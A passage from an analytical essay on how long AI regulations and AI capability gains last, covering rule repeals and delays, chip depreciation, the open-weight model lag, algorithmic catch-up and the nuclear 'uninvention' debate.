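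All three bodies survived by taking on work that their governments wanted done. The American institute is the AI industry's main contact in the government, and it gives companies expert testing without binding rules. Patashnik found that reforms last when they create groups with a reason to defend them, and the companies that get this testing are one such group. They would have much less reason to defend an institute that could block their products.

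### Statutes and a company's promise

The EU AI Act became law in 2024, with its duties due to take effect in stages. The duties for high-risk AI, in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days earlier. Gaikwad and colleagues give the new start as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the start moves back a year, to August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The same amendment also tightened the law by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

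Colorado's legislature passed the first broad American AI law in May 2024, to protect people from discrimination when companies use AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026. Gaikwad and colleagues report that the new law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives consumers notice, a way to correct errors and human review, and that only the state attorney general can enforce it. The original law included the same three protections and the same enforcement rule, so Colorado has kept a good part of it, though neither version has yet taken effect.

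In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made the developers of the largest models liable for some catastrophic harms. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a much milder law that requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. Freitas-Groff found that proposals that failed in Congress also often passed later in a weaker form. California might have no such law today if campaigners had given up after the veto, but the milder law might also have passed without the first campaign.

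New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A narrower Illinois law, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate.

The federal government has tried to weaken state AI laws without passing one of its own. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his order criticised Colorado's law in particular. Colorado's legislature replaced that law five months later. Local companies had lobbied against the law since before it passed, so the order may have made little difference.

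Companies can drop their own promises without any such process to slow them. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. Semafor reported that the company dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise had lasted 29 months, longer than any order in the table, but Anthropic dropped it before it had ever required a long halt, which is when a promise to pause would matter most.

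State law can make such promises a little firmer. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its published framework. It can still weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any significant change.

### Whether binding form predicts survival

Gaikwad and colleagues claim that "the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts". In their account, a president can quickly order agencies to list the AI systems they run, and this record-keeping lasts. Agency policies that let people challenge a decision are also quick to adopt but easy to revoke, while statutes that grant this right are slow to pass but durable. The claim takes up one paragraph of a study of North Carolina, and the evidence for it comes from a few other cases in the United States, Canada and the European Union. The study itself is based on interviews with nine members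 of the state's AI council and 49 documents from 19 states.

The table gives the claim some support. The government repealed or replaced every order, memorandum and agency rule from before 2026 within 15 months. Of the five statutes, legislators replaced one, postponed part of another, amended a third before it applied, and left two alone. But all three bodies survived without a statute. The inventories and the notices to the public also fit the claim poorly, because both were executive branch instructions and only the inventories lasted. Legal form may still be part of the reason, since Congress wrote the inventory requirement into a law in December 2022. But it also matters that listing its own software takes an agency little effort and offends nobody.

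A statute can also be passed and never take effect. Executive Order 14110 applied for almost 15 months, while the EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's original law have never applied. If the critical period is only a few years away, an order that starts at once might give more protection than a statute with a two-year delay, because legislators use the delay to reconsider. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act never took effect either. The government introduced it in 2022, and the bill lapsed in January 2025.

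The table also allows a rough estimate of the half-life of AI rules. The fourteen cases add up to about 23 years of existence, counting each until someone repealed or replaced it or until late November 2026. In that time there were five losses: the Biden order, the agency memorandum, the chip rule, the Colorado law and Anthropic's pledge. If the risk of loss is constant, the half-life is about 3.2 years. The answer depends on what counts as a loss:

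| What counts as a loss | Losses | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal with no immediate replacement | 3 | 5.8 years |
| Also replacement by a different version | 5 | 3.2 years |
| Also the EU delay | 6 | 2.6 years |

These figures are close to the four-year half-life in the earlier arithmetic and far from the 50 years that Freitas-Groff estimated for state policies, but they deserve little weight because they rest on only five losses. Chance alone could produce this record if the true half-life were anywhere from about 1.4 to 10 years. That range is too narrow because it treats the cases as independent, when one election explains the loss of the Biden order, the memorandum and the chip rule. If Kamala Harris had won in 2024, all three might still be in force, in which case the same calculation would give a half-life of just under ten years.

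The choice of well-known cases also shortens the half-life estimate. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a count of 131 state AI laws passed in the United States in 2024, up from one in 2016, and most of these laws have never made national news. Laws that attract little attention tend to last longer, so a full list would probably give a longer half-life. But many of these laws have little to do with dangerous AI systems, and the well-known cases are probably the better guide to the rules that would matter most in the critical period.

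Three years is too short to show how a rule fares when the government that made it is replaced twice, or whether rules that survive their first few years become safe from repeal. California's law is slightly younger than Executive Order 14110 was on the day Trump revoked it. The record also covers formal changes better than changes in practice. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that used public records to check whether agencies had carried out 45 earlier federal AI requirements, and could confirm it for fewer than 40% of them. If that is typical, many rules do very little even while they are in force, and repealing them loses less than it appears to.

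### Whether an order was worth winning without a statute

People who campaign for AI legislation disagree about whether the Biden order was a mistake. Its critics say it would have reduced the risk of catastrophe only slightly, because a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and then release it anyway. They say real protection would have needed further laws, and they think the order made those laws harder to pass because only one party supported it and campaigners had gone around Congress to get it. They want campaigners to insist on sponsors from both parties, even if that takes longer.

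The order's defenders say that it made safety testing more prominent inside the companies and got politicians to consider regulating the training of models as well as their sale. They also think that reporting requirements give a company a reason to fix its model's faults before it has to tell the government about them. Many campaigners believed that Congress would do nothing for years, and if time is short and no statute is available, a weak order may be the best option.

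Biden's order lost AI governance some Republican support, though less than critics fear. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) reports that the party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, calling it "dangerous" and saying it imposed "radical left-wing ideas". That suggests Biden's backing made the order a target. But Republican senators kept sponsoring the bill to protect the testing institute, and Lutnick kept the institute. Republicans seem to have objected to the order and its language more than to government testing.

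Gaikwad and colleagues describe another possible drawback, which they call "legitimacy before protection". A government that publishes lists of its AI systems and a plan for managing them may earn public trust before anyone has a right to challenge a decision. Legislators may then conclude that somebody is already dealing with AI. The researchers say they haven't shown this happening. By this reasoning, the Biden order may have reduced the pressure for a statute between 2023 and 2025. Nothing in the record proves this or rules it out, but Congress passes few technology laws anyway, so the order probably displaced little legislation.

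On balance, the order seems to have been worth winning, though not worth much political capital. It produced a year and a quarter of disclosure, as well as reports and guidance that outlasted it. Campaigners gave up little for it unless they could have won a bipartisan law in 2023. The failure of the 2024 institute bill, which had sponsors from both parties, suggests they couldn't have.

### Race framing and the dismantling of rules

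*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) blames the loss of these rules on framing AI development as a race between countries. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any risk reduction oversight could achieve, so a country should win first and write rules later.

He gives several American examples. In January 2025 the White House justified its change of policy by calling Biden's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Companies used the same argument. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, and OpenAI told the government that state rules could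 weaken national security.

China's government may have reasoned in a similar way. Its 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have required licences before release. The final version in July dropped that requirement, along with an unrealistic requirement that everything a model produces be true. It kept the censorship rules, the security assessments and the duty to register algorithms. Abiri says he has to infer the government's motives from public statements because it doesn't publish its deliberations.

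Abiri shows that politicians and companies often used the race argument, but it is harder to show that the argument caused the repeals. The AI passage in the 2024 Republican platform complains about lost innovation and left-wing ideas, calls for AI "rooted in free speech and human flourishing", and doesn't mention China. Partisanship might have been enough to end Biden's executive order on AI, with the race argument added afterwards as a respectable reason. The argument also failed its hardest test in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a bill.

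Race framing can also support rules. The Biden administration defended the chip diffusion rule as a way to keep the American lead over China. The Trump administration cited the same goal when it rescinded the rule so that American companies could sell more chips abroad. The testing institute also gained from the rivalry, because its job now includes assessing Chinese models. Race framing seems to affect which rules survive more than how many. Rules that only restrain companies at home are more at risk than those that can be presented as helping against a rival.

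Abiri thinks that giving up AI rules is a mistake even for a government that cares only about winning. He cites a popular ranking of chatbots in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. If leads are that short, a country gives up its rules for an advantage that lasts months. This complicates the ratchet argument, because the lead fades only as the capability spreads to more countries, which then need rules too.

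### What came back after the repeal

The Trump administration began to rebuild federal oversight in 2026. In May the testing institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that officials can test models before and after release, and that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. The agreements build on earlier ones, which the government had renegotiated to fit its new policy. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary cyber assessments. That month the Commerce Department also temporarily used export controls to restrict some of Anthropic's models.

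On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that five days after the signing Trump created a new body under the Director of National Intelligence, with the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary among its members. CNA describes the director's task as coordinating federal efforts to keep the American lead in AI, so the new body is at least as likely to speed up AI as to restrain it.

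The federal government required companies to report their tests of the most advanced models for 15 months, then had no order on the subject for about 17, and now has a voluntary one. Unlike the Mexico City policy, which changes with the president's party, the rules came back under the same president who had repealed them, mainly because of fear of new cyber capabilities. The outlook for governance is therefore better than the ratchet argument implies, since dangerous capabilities can revive the rules, but the revived rules are weaker than the ones they followed.

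An order on safety testing has been in force for about 20 of the 37 months since October 2023, or 54%. Without the voluntary order, the share is about 41%. Both figures fall between the 30% and 60% thresholds in the earlier arithmetic, so this record isn't enough to determine whether attention did net good. It is also weak evidence about the next few years, because the two orders came from particular presidents responding to particular events.

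In November 2026 voters elected a Democratic Congress, which takes office in January 2027 and will face a Republican president for two years. Democrats can hold hearings and block bills, but a new law will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If every member votes, that is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. In his first term Trump vetoed ten bills and Congress overrode him once, on the annual defence bill. Campaigners who want an AI statute before 2029 will probably try to attach it to a defence or spending bill that both parties need to pass.

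Such a law would have to satisfy both parties, which might make it short and modest but would also remove the main motive for repeal. Trump's orders will probably stay in force until he leaves office in January 2029, when the next president could cancel them as quickly as he cancelled Biden's.

The election also makes it harder for Congress to override state laws. Gaikwad and colleagues found that Congress had not done so by September 2026, and that the proposals they reviewed covered AI development but left states free to set rules for their own purchases. Those proposals would therefore most threaten the California and New York laws on advanced models. One current proposal would override state laws for three years, much less than the ten-year ban that the Senate rejected. But if the critical period begins within those three years, a temporary suspension would do as much harm as a repeal.

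## Measurements of how long compute, models and know-how last

The best-known AI rules since 2023 have had a half-life of perhaps three years, and the ratchet argument holds only if capability gains fade more slowly than that. Attention to AI can make chips, trained models and know-how arrive sooner, and there is some data on how long each lasts.

### The dispute over chip lifetimes

AI companies train and run their models mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and come mostly from Nvidia. A company that buys GPUs has to estimate how long they will last, because its accounts spread the purchase price over that period as a yearly expense called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Shivaram Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses if spread over four years and $5,000 if spread over eight.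 A company that assumes a longer life therefore reports higher profits in the early years.

The largest buyers have lengthened their estimates of how long their equipment lasts. According to Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates* (2025), Alphabet and Microsoft raised theirs from three years in 2020 to six. Amazon also reached six, then cut its estimate to five for some equipment in 2025. Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years, which reduced its depreciation by $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

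Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, regards these long lives as a kind of fraud. The National Law Review reports that he thinks two to three years is realistic. Rajgopal cites his estimate that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* reports that he said in October 2026 that what people used to think of as a four-year cycle is probably eight years or more.

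Almost everyone in the dispute has a stake in the answer:

| Estimate from | Life of an AI chip | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia | 8 years or more | Sells the chips |
| Alphabet, Microsoft | 6 years | Report higher profits if chips last longer |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Reports higher profits if chips last longer |
| Some banks and credit investors | 3 to 4 years | Lose money if chips lose value before borrowers repay |
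| Michael Burry | 2 to 3 years | Had bet against Nvidia's shares |

The lenders' figure comes from Mint's *Nvidia wants AI chips to become fungible asset*. In August 2026, Nvidia announced a $500 billion plan to help AI developers borrow against their chips. If lenders come to believe the chips last eight years, they will charge less for these loans and developers will be able to buy more chips, which could speed up AI development.

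### What happens to old chips

GPUs rarely break. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from Delta, a university computing cluster in Illinois, where operators replaced only six cards. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for the A100, a chip from 2020, and 0.82% for its successor, the H100. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of the same cluster, lists 320 H100s where Zeoli lists 608. The lower count would roughly double the H100 rate but leave it below 2%. Cloud companies rented out older Nvidia chips for seven to nine years, and the chips still worked when they were retired.

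A chip's price falls much faster than the chip wears out. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracks eBay listings for the V100, released in 2018, and the A100. By March 2026 a V100 cost $60, 99.4% below its original price, and an A100 cost $1,900, down 84.2%. At a steady rate of decline, the V100's price would have halved every 1.1 years and the A100's every 2.2 years. Rents have fallen more slowly. Zeoli reports that an A100 rented for $4.10 an hour in 2020 and for between $1.02 and $1.58 six years later, a half-life of about three and a half years. An A100 costs only about $0.40 an hour to run, so owners have good reason to keep it running.

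Chip prices also depend on current demand. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. The hourly rate on one-year contracts fell to $1.70 by October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026 as companies ran short of computing power. Multiplayer.it reports resale figures that put the B200, a newer chip, at 158% of its original price. Because a shortage caused these rises, they are weak evidence of how long older chips will remain useful once supply catches up.

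The ratchet argument depends on how much an old chip adds to what the leading companies can do now, which neither its accounting life nor its market price measures. Rajgopal's replacement value, the cost today of buying the same amount of useful computing, comes close to measuring this. It falls whenever newer chips do the same work more cheaply, even if the old chip runs perfectly.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 each year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a cluster that led the world three years ago would have roughly 6% of the performance of today's leader (1/2.5³ = 0.064).

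This can be converted into months of progress. Suppose attention leads a company to build an extra cluster as powerful as the current leading one, and the company can always combine it with the newest machine. At first, the extra cluster doubles the available computing power, which equals about nine months of growth at 2.5 times a year.

| Years since the cluster was built | Share of the new leader's performance | Head start that remains |
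|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 9.1 months |
| 1 | 40% | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 16% | 1.9 months |
| 3 | 6.4% | 0.8 months |

After three years, about 91% of the head start is gone. The actual loss is probably larger, because old and new chips work badly together on one training run and companies usually move the old ones to lighter work. But growth might be slower than 2.5 times a year. The leading machine of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, was a little over 50 times as powerful as the leader of 2019, which is closer to doubling each year. At that rate, a three-year-old cluster would still have about an eighth of the leader's performance.

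Either way, chips bought early lose most of their importance within three years, and the rules have a half-life at least that long. This does not hold if attention also makes chip purchases grow faster.

### What outlasts the chips

Other parts of a data centre last much longer than its GPUs. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) gives lifetimes for the equipment at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Its GPUs do intensive work for five or six years and lighter work for several more. The cooling system lasts 20 years and the power equipment 25. These lifetimes are still shorter than those of assets built in earlier industrial booms. Fortune (2026) compares AI hardware with steel mills and rail tracks, which their owners depreciated over 40 to 45 years.

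A power connection built for one generation of chips can therefore serve several more, although, as Rajgopal notes, new chips may need new buildings, power and cooling. Even then, a site with a large grid connection is a much better starting point than an undeveloped one. Existing chip factories and workers who know how to run them are likewise a much better starting point than having neither.

A chip bought early can also earn enough to pay for its replacement before it becomes obsolete. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. At the rents of the time, it earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so it paid for itself in about 17 months. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also finds that new data centres usually earn back their cost within a few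 quarters. This record of returns makes investors more willing to pay for the next chip.

If Burry is right, this expectation may not hold, because companies would discover that their chips had lost value, report lower profits and cut their orders. Fortune (2025) quotes another critic, who estimates a chip's economic life at one to two years and argues that demand is high only because a few companies subsidise the computing their customers use. Such a crash would cancel much of the capability gain from attention, and might leave spending temporarily lower than it would have been without the boom. It would also flood the market with cheap chips.

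### Closed models and published weights

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can retire or delete it, and companies have shelved finished models. Nobody can do that once a developer publishes the weights, so it matters how long the best published models take to match the best closed ones.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measured how far the best open-weight models (those with published weights) were behind the best closed models, using an index that combines the results of many tests. The average gap between January and late May was four months, up from three months for 2023 to October 2025.

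The four-month figure is based on a generous standard. Epoch re-estimated the scores from many random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points. The best closed score rose at about 13 points a year between August 2025 and April 2026, so the gap equals about seven months of progress.

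Other measurements give similar figures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a furniture-assembly reasoning test on which open models trailed by about seven months. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't prepare for. But open models are now good enough for commercial use. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge the best of them capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

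For perhaps four to seven months after the first closed model gains a dangerous ability, a government could in principle remove that ability from the world by ordering a few companies to delete their models.

Distillation shortens this window. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, records the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model picks up much of the stronger one's ability at a small part of the cost. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it also published six smaller models trained on R1's answers. Small models need less hardware, and *DumpsterCluster* describes running a model with 70 billion parameters on second-hand $60 chips.

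Distillation also means that a closed model's abilities may survive its deletion if other developers have already trained on its answers. But distillation requires a stronger model to copy. If the best closed models stopped improving, distillation would help open developers catch up, but would then help them much less in going further.

Published weights are permanent, but the effect of publishing a particular model is usually short-lived. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, and its largest version scores 113 on Epoch's index. Less than four months later the Chinese company 01.AI published Yi-34B, which scores 117. By April 2026 the best open model in Epoch's data, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. If Meta had kept Llama 2 private, people who wanted an open model would soon have had a better one anyway. However, 01.AI had borrowed the Llama design, so Yi might have arrived later or been weaker without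 it.

The exception is an ability that is dangerous regardless of how good other models are. A model that can design a pathogen doesn't become safer when a better model appears. It becomes less dangerous only if defences improve, as they can when software companies fix the flaws a model can exploit. If attention brings forward the publication of such a model by six months, the world loses six months of preparation that it can't recover later.

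### Methods and the people who know them

Know-how is even harder to remove than weights, because it is in published papers and in skills that engineers take with them when they change jobs. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI developed it for language models, and some of them later moved to DeepMind and Anthropic. In a 2023 debate about RLHF's effects, a commenter argued that Anthropic's early use of it wasn't independent evidence that others would have developed it, because so many of Anthropic's staff came from OpenAI.

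But an idea that nobody can take back may still make little difference if other people were about to have it. Paul Christiano, who led some of the RLHF work, points out in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that within two months of OpenAI releasing GPT-3 in 2020, several people had independently thought of getting a model to reason step by step. Keeping the idea secret in one place would have delayed it very little. Conjecture, an AI safety company, thinks it is dangerous to apply this reasoning generally, because markets come close to efficiency only where competition is heavy, so it isn't safe to assume that somebody else would soon have done the same work.

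Researchers can estimate how quickly know-how spreads by measuring how much computing power developers need to match an ability someone else has already reached. They call the fall in this requirement catch-up algorithmic progress. A 2024 Epoch AI study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that the requirement halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, it fell by about two-thirds a year.

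In December 2025 the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, published a much higher estimate for 2023 to 2025. The team estimated a 16-fold reduction a year using the median across ability levels, and about a 60-fold reduction using a weighted average. It called this a quick analysis that might contain serious mistakes.

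A developer with a hundredth of the computing power that the leader used for a model could match that model after about 4.2 years if the gap shrinks by a factor of three each year. It would take about 1.7 years at a factor of 16 and 1.1 years at a factor of 60.

The estimates disagree partly because Epoch's study looked mainly at the initial stage of training, while MIRI's also covered later stages such as RLHF, where much of the recent progress has happened. Distillation probably also raises the recent figures, since a model that learns from a stronger one's answers needs less computing power even without better methods. Many developers also train with popular tests in mind, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

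The estimated rate also depends on which models are compared. In Epoch's data, DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, scored higher than GPT-4 from March 2023 with about a sixth of the computing power, which means the computing power needed fell at least 2.8-fold a year. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B came out only five months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored higher with about a seventh of the computing power, a pace of more than 100-fold a year. Both comparisons rely on outside estimates of computing power, which companies don't publish. The true rate for recent models is probably well above threefold a year, but the 60-fold figure is unreliable.

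Fast catch-up affects the ratchet argument in two ways. It makes each ability harder for any government to control, because more people get it soon after the leader does. But it also makes each developer's own discoveries matter less, because competitors soon catch up.

### Dependence on AI

People might also find it hard to give up AI because they had lost the skills it replaced. A capability gain would then last for social reasons, even if someone could switch the models off.

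Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe this with a mathematical model. People's skill, H, changes over time according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where D is the share of the work that people hand over to AI. The part with α is learning, which needs practice and is slower for people who have little skill to begin with. The part with β is forgetting. People hand over more work as the AI's ability, K, rises above their own. When K is below 0.80, on a scale where 1 equals a human expert, people in the simulations keep more than 80% of their skill. At 0.90 they keep about 16%, and they recover extremely slowly even if the AI disappears.

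These results are model predictions that nobody has measured. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate using other people's studies, each of which supplied a single observation. In one, 19 experienced doctors found 21% fewer precancerous growths after using AI assistance for 12 weeks and then losing it. In another, students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17% lower on exams without it. The researchers acknowledge that the model was bound to fit each study, because they had one observation to match and one rate to adjust. Their larger test uses school mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The data run from 2003 to 2022, so nearly all of them predate AI chatbots.

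The irreversibility also comes largely from Park and colleagues' assumption that ε, the ability to learn from almost nothing, is 0.01. A higher value would let people relearn faster, and schools teach beginners every year. On the model's scale, GPT-4 had already passed the danger point of about 0.85 in March 2023, yet nobody has reported a collapse of skills as large as the model predicts. The process could take longer than three years, but so far dependence is only a plausible reason some capability gains might be hard to reverse.

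### How much progress is later given back

Christiano made the best-known case for a large w in the earlier formula, arguing that much of a capability gain washes out because it makes later progress slower.

Critics said that Christiano's RLHF research had made chatbots profitable and so sped up AI. Christiano (2023) replied that holding the research back would have left people underestimating language models for longer. Once they noticed their mistake, they would have rushed to invest, starting from a lower level of spending with more easy improvements still to make. He thought this would cancel most of the time gained by the delay. By the same reasoning, if attention leads companies to make easy improvements and raise their budgets sooner, fewer easy improvements and less room for larger budgets remain afterwards.

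In his post on sharing information, also from 2023, he guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better language-model agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) would slow later progress by half a day, with a plausible range from zero to 0.9 days. He also thought that time close to the arrival of dangerous systems is worth at least twice as much as time today, because researchers can then study the real dangers and governments pay attention. Losing one day now to gain half a day later could therefore be an even trade. He still considered faster investment harmful on balance, but much less harmful than people feared.

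The figure of one half applies to agents because companies were spending little on them at the time. Christiano notes that the average across all kinds of progress has to be zero, because if everything arrives a day earlier, powerful AI does too. He expects some of a gain in software to be lost later. For the quantity and quality of chips he expects a figure well below zero, meaning that a day gained now becomes more than a day gained later. Most of the money that AI has attracted since 2023 went into chips and data centres, where his argument gives the least reason to expect early gains to be offset later.

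Christiano's critics think that early progress creates momentum, because success attracts money and talent that produce more success. He replied that the previous ten years suggested the opposite. One commenter in a related debate had looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and found no sign that large jumps slowed later progress, although he called the work very preliminary.

The same debates produced estimates of how much attention to AI speeds up its development. Christiano guessed that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. His main critic guessed eight to 16 weeks, because the release set off competition between Microsoft and Google. At the earlier illustrative rate of 0.2 percentage points of risk a month, one week adds about 0.05 points and 16 weeks about 0.7. Warnings about AI surely attracted less investment than ChatGPT did,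 so they probably added even less risk, if either guess is near the truth. However, both guesses were made before most of the spending boom.

Spending on AI shows no sign of slowing after the rush that followed ChatGPT. Growth should have slowed by now if faster progress is soon offset by slower progress later. Zeoli puts the capital spending of the four largest buyers at about $230 billion in 2024, $380 billion in 2025 and $670 billion planned for 2026, which would raise annual growth from 65% to 76%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with its earlier projection.

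Progress in the models hasn't slowed either. The best score in Epoch's data rose about 10 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 (126) to GPT-5 in August 2025 (150), then about 13 points a year to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 (159). The error range around each recent score is about 11 points wide, so this doesn't prove that progress sped up, but it gives no support to the idea that the early rush has begun to slow progress.

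The limits on chips fit Christiano's argument better. The rise in rents and the B200's resale price show that buyers want more chips than manufacturers can supply, and Epoch finds that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. When supply can't grow quickly, extra money mostly raises prices. Attention in 2026 may therefore add less computing power in the short run than the same attention would have added in 2023. Christiano's example is that if laboratories buy every available GPU, they can train bigger models next year, but the next increase requires manufacturers to make more GPUs, and the one after that requires new factories.

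But high prices also pay for those factories and for new power supplies. Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island that will reopen years after the deal. A shortage therefore delays the effect of attention, but it also leads to some equipment that lasts for decades.

Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. At 70% a year, the four buyers would spend about $3.3 trillion in 2029, roughly a tenth of the American economy. Once growth slows, money spent early would leave less room for increases later. Almost none of the gain will have faded if the critical period begins before that slowdown, but half or more might have if it begins well afterwards. Either result could change if AI systems take over much of AI research, because an early lead could then grow instead of shrinking.

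The claim that nobody can undo capability gains is weakest for chips, because a one-off purchase loses nine-tenths of its effect in three years even if nobody tries to undo it. Taken literally, the claim holds best for published weights and methods, but similar ones would often have appeared within months anyway. Added capacity to make chips and supply them with power comes closest to the kind of permanence the ratchet argument needs. It lasts for decades and supports every later generation of chips, and spending so far shows no sign that slower growth later is offsetting the growth brought forward.

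## Cases in which a technology was held back, withdrawn or forgotten

Capability gains can fade even when nobody tries to reverse them. Premise 4 of the ratchet argument makes the stronger claim that nobody could reverse them by trying. Governments, scientists and companies have held back or withdrawn a fair number of technologies, and these cases partly test that claim. Know-how should be the hardest thing to take back, and the best-known study of whether people can lose it concerns nuclear weapons.

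### Forgetting how to build a bomb

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, though most specialists think they cannot. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which is hard to put into words and which people learn through practice and from one another. Tacit knowledge dies out if nobody practises it and nobody new learns it. If governments stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, anyone who wanted them back would have to reinvent them, even with every diagram still on file.

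The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), starts with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join it, because he thought putting a bomb together would be easy once the factories had made enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory was for 43 people, but less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff. Much of the extra work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and firing all the detonators at the same moment.

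MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that a newcomer with a good background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook but gave up. The laboratories' computer programs had as many as a million lines, yet designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured force of the explosion came within 25% of it. Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress their own judgement. But neither the few who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists denied that judgement mattered.

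Countries that tried to copy the American bomb also found it hard. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description and diagram of the bomb, but Soviet scientists still needed four years. Their leader asked for 70 people to design the weapon and needed many times that number. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos and who wrote a manual from memory, but its bomb took five years, compared with about three for the original. Iraq began its programme in the mid-1970s and bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies. It had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled staff and partly because Israel had bombed its reactor.

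A project's length is a poor measure of how much people had to relearn, though. Each of these countries had to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which was usually a much bigger job than designing the weapon. Britain had little more than 1,000 people on weapons work in 1952, about a third of the technical staff at Los Alamos, so five British years may have involved less effort than three American ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the two jobs can't be separated in the record.

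A bigger objection is that relearning something is usually easier than discovering it. MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why it should be, but they concede that three things would help anyone starting again. People now know that a bomb is possible and roughly which designs work, so they would be less likely to give up and would waste less effort. They could learn many of the skills in civilian nuclear power or the conventional arms industry. And someone willing to accept a crude weapon might need much less skill than the official programmes did. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb made that step faster than the Americans had, which supports the objection.

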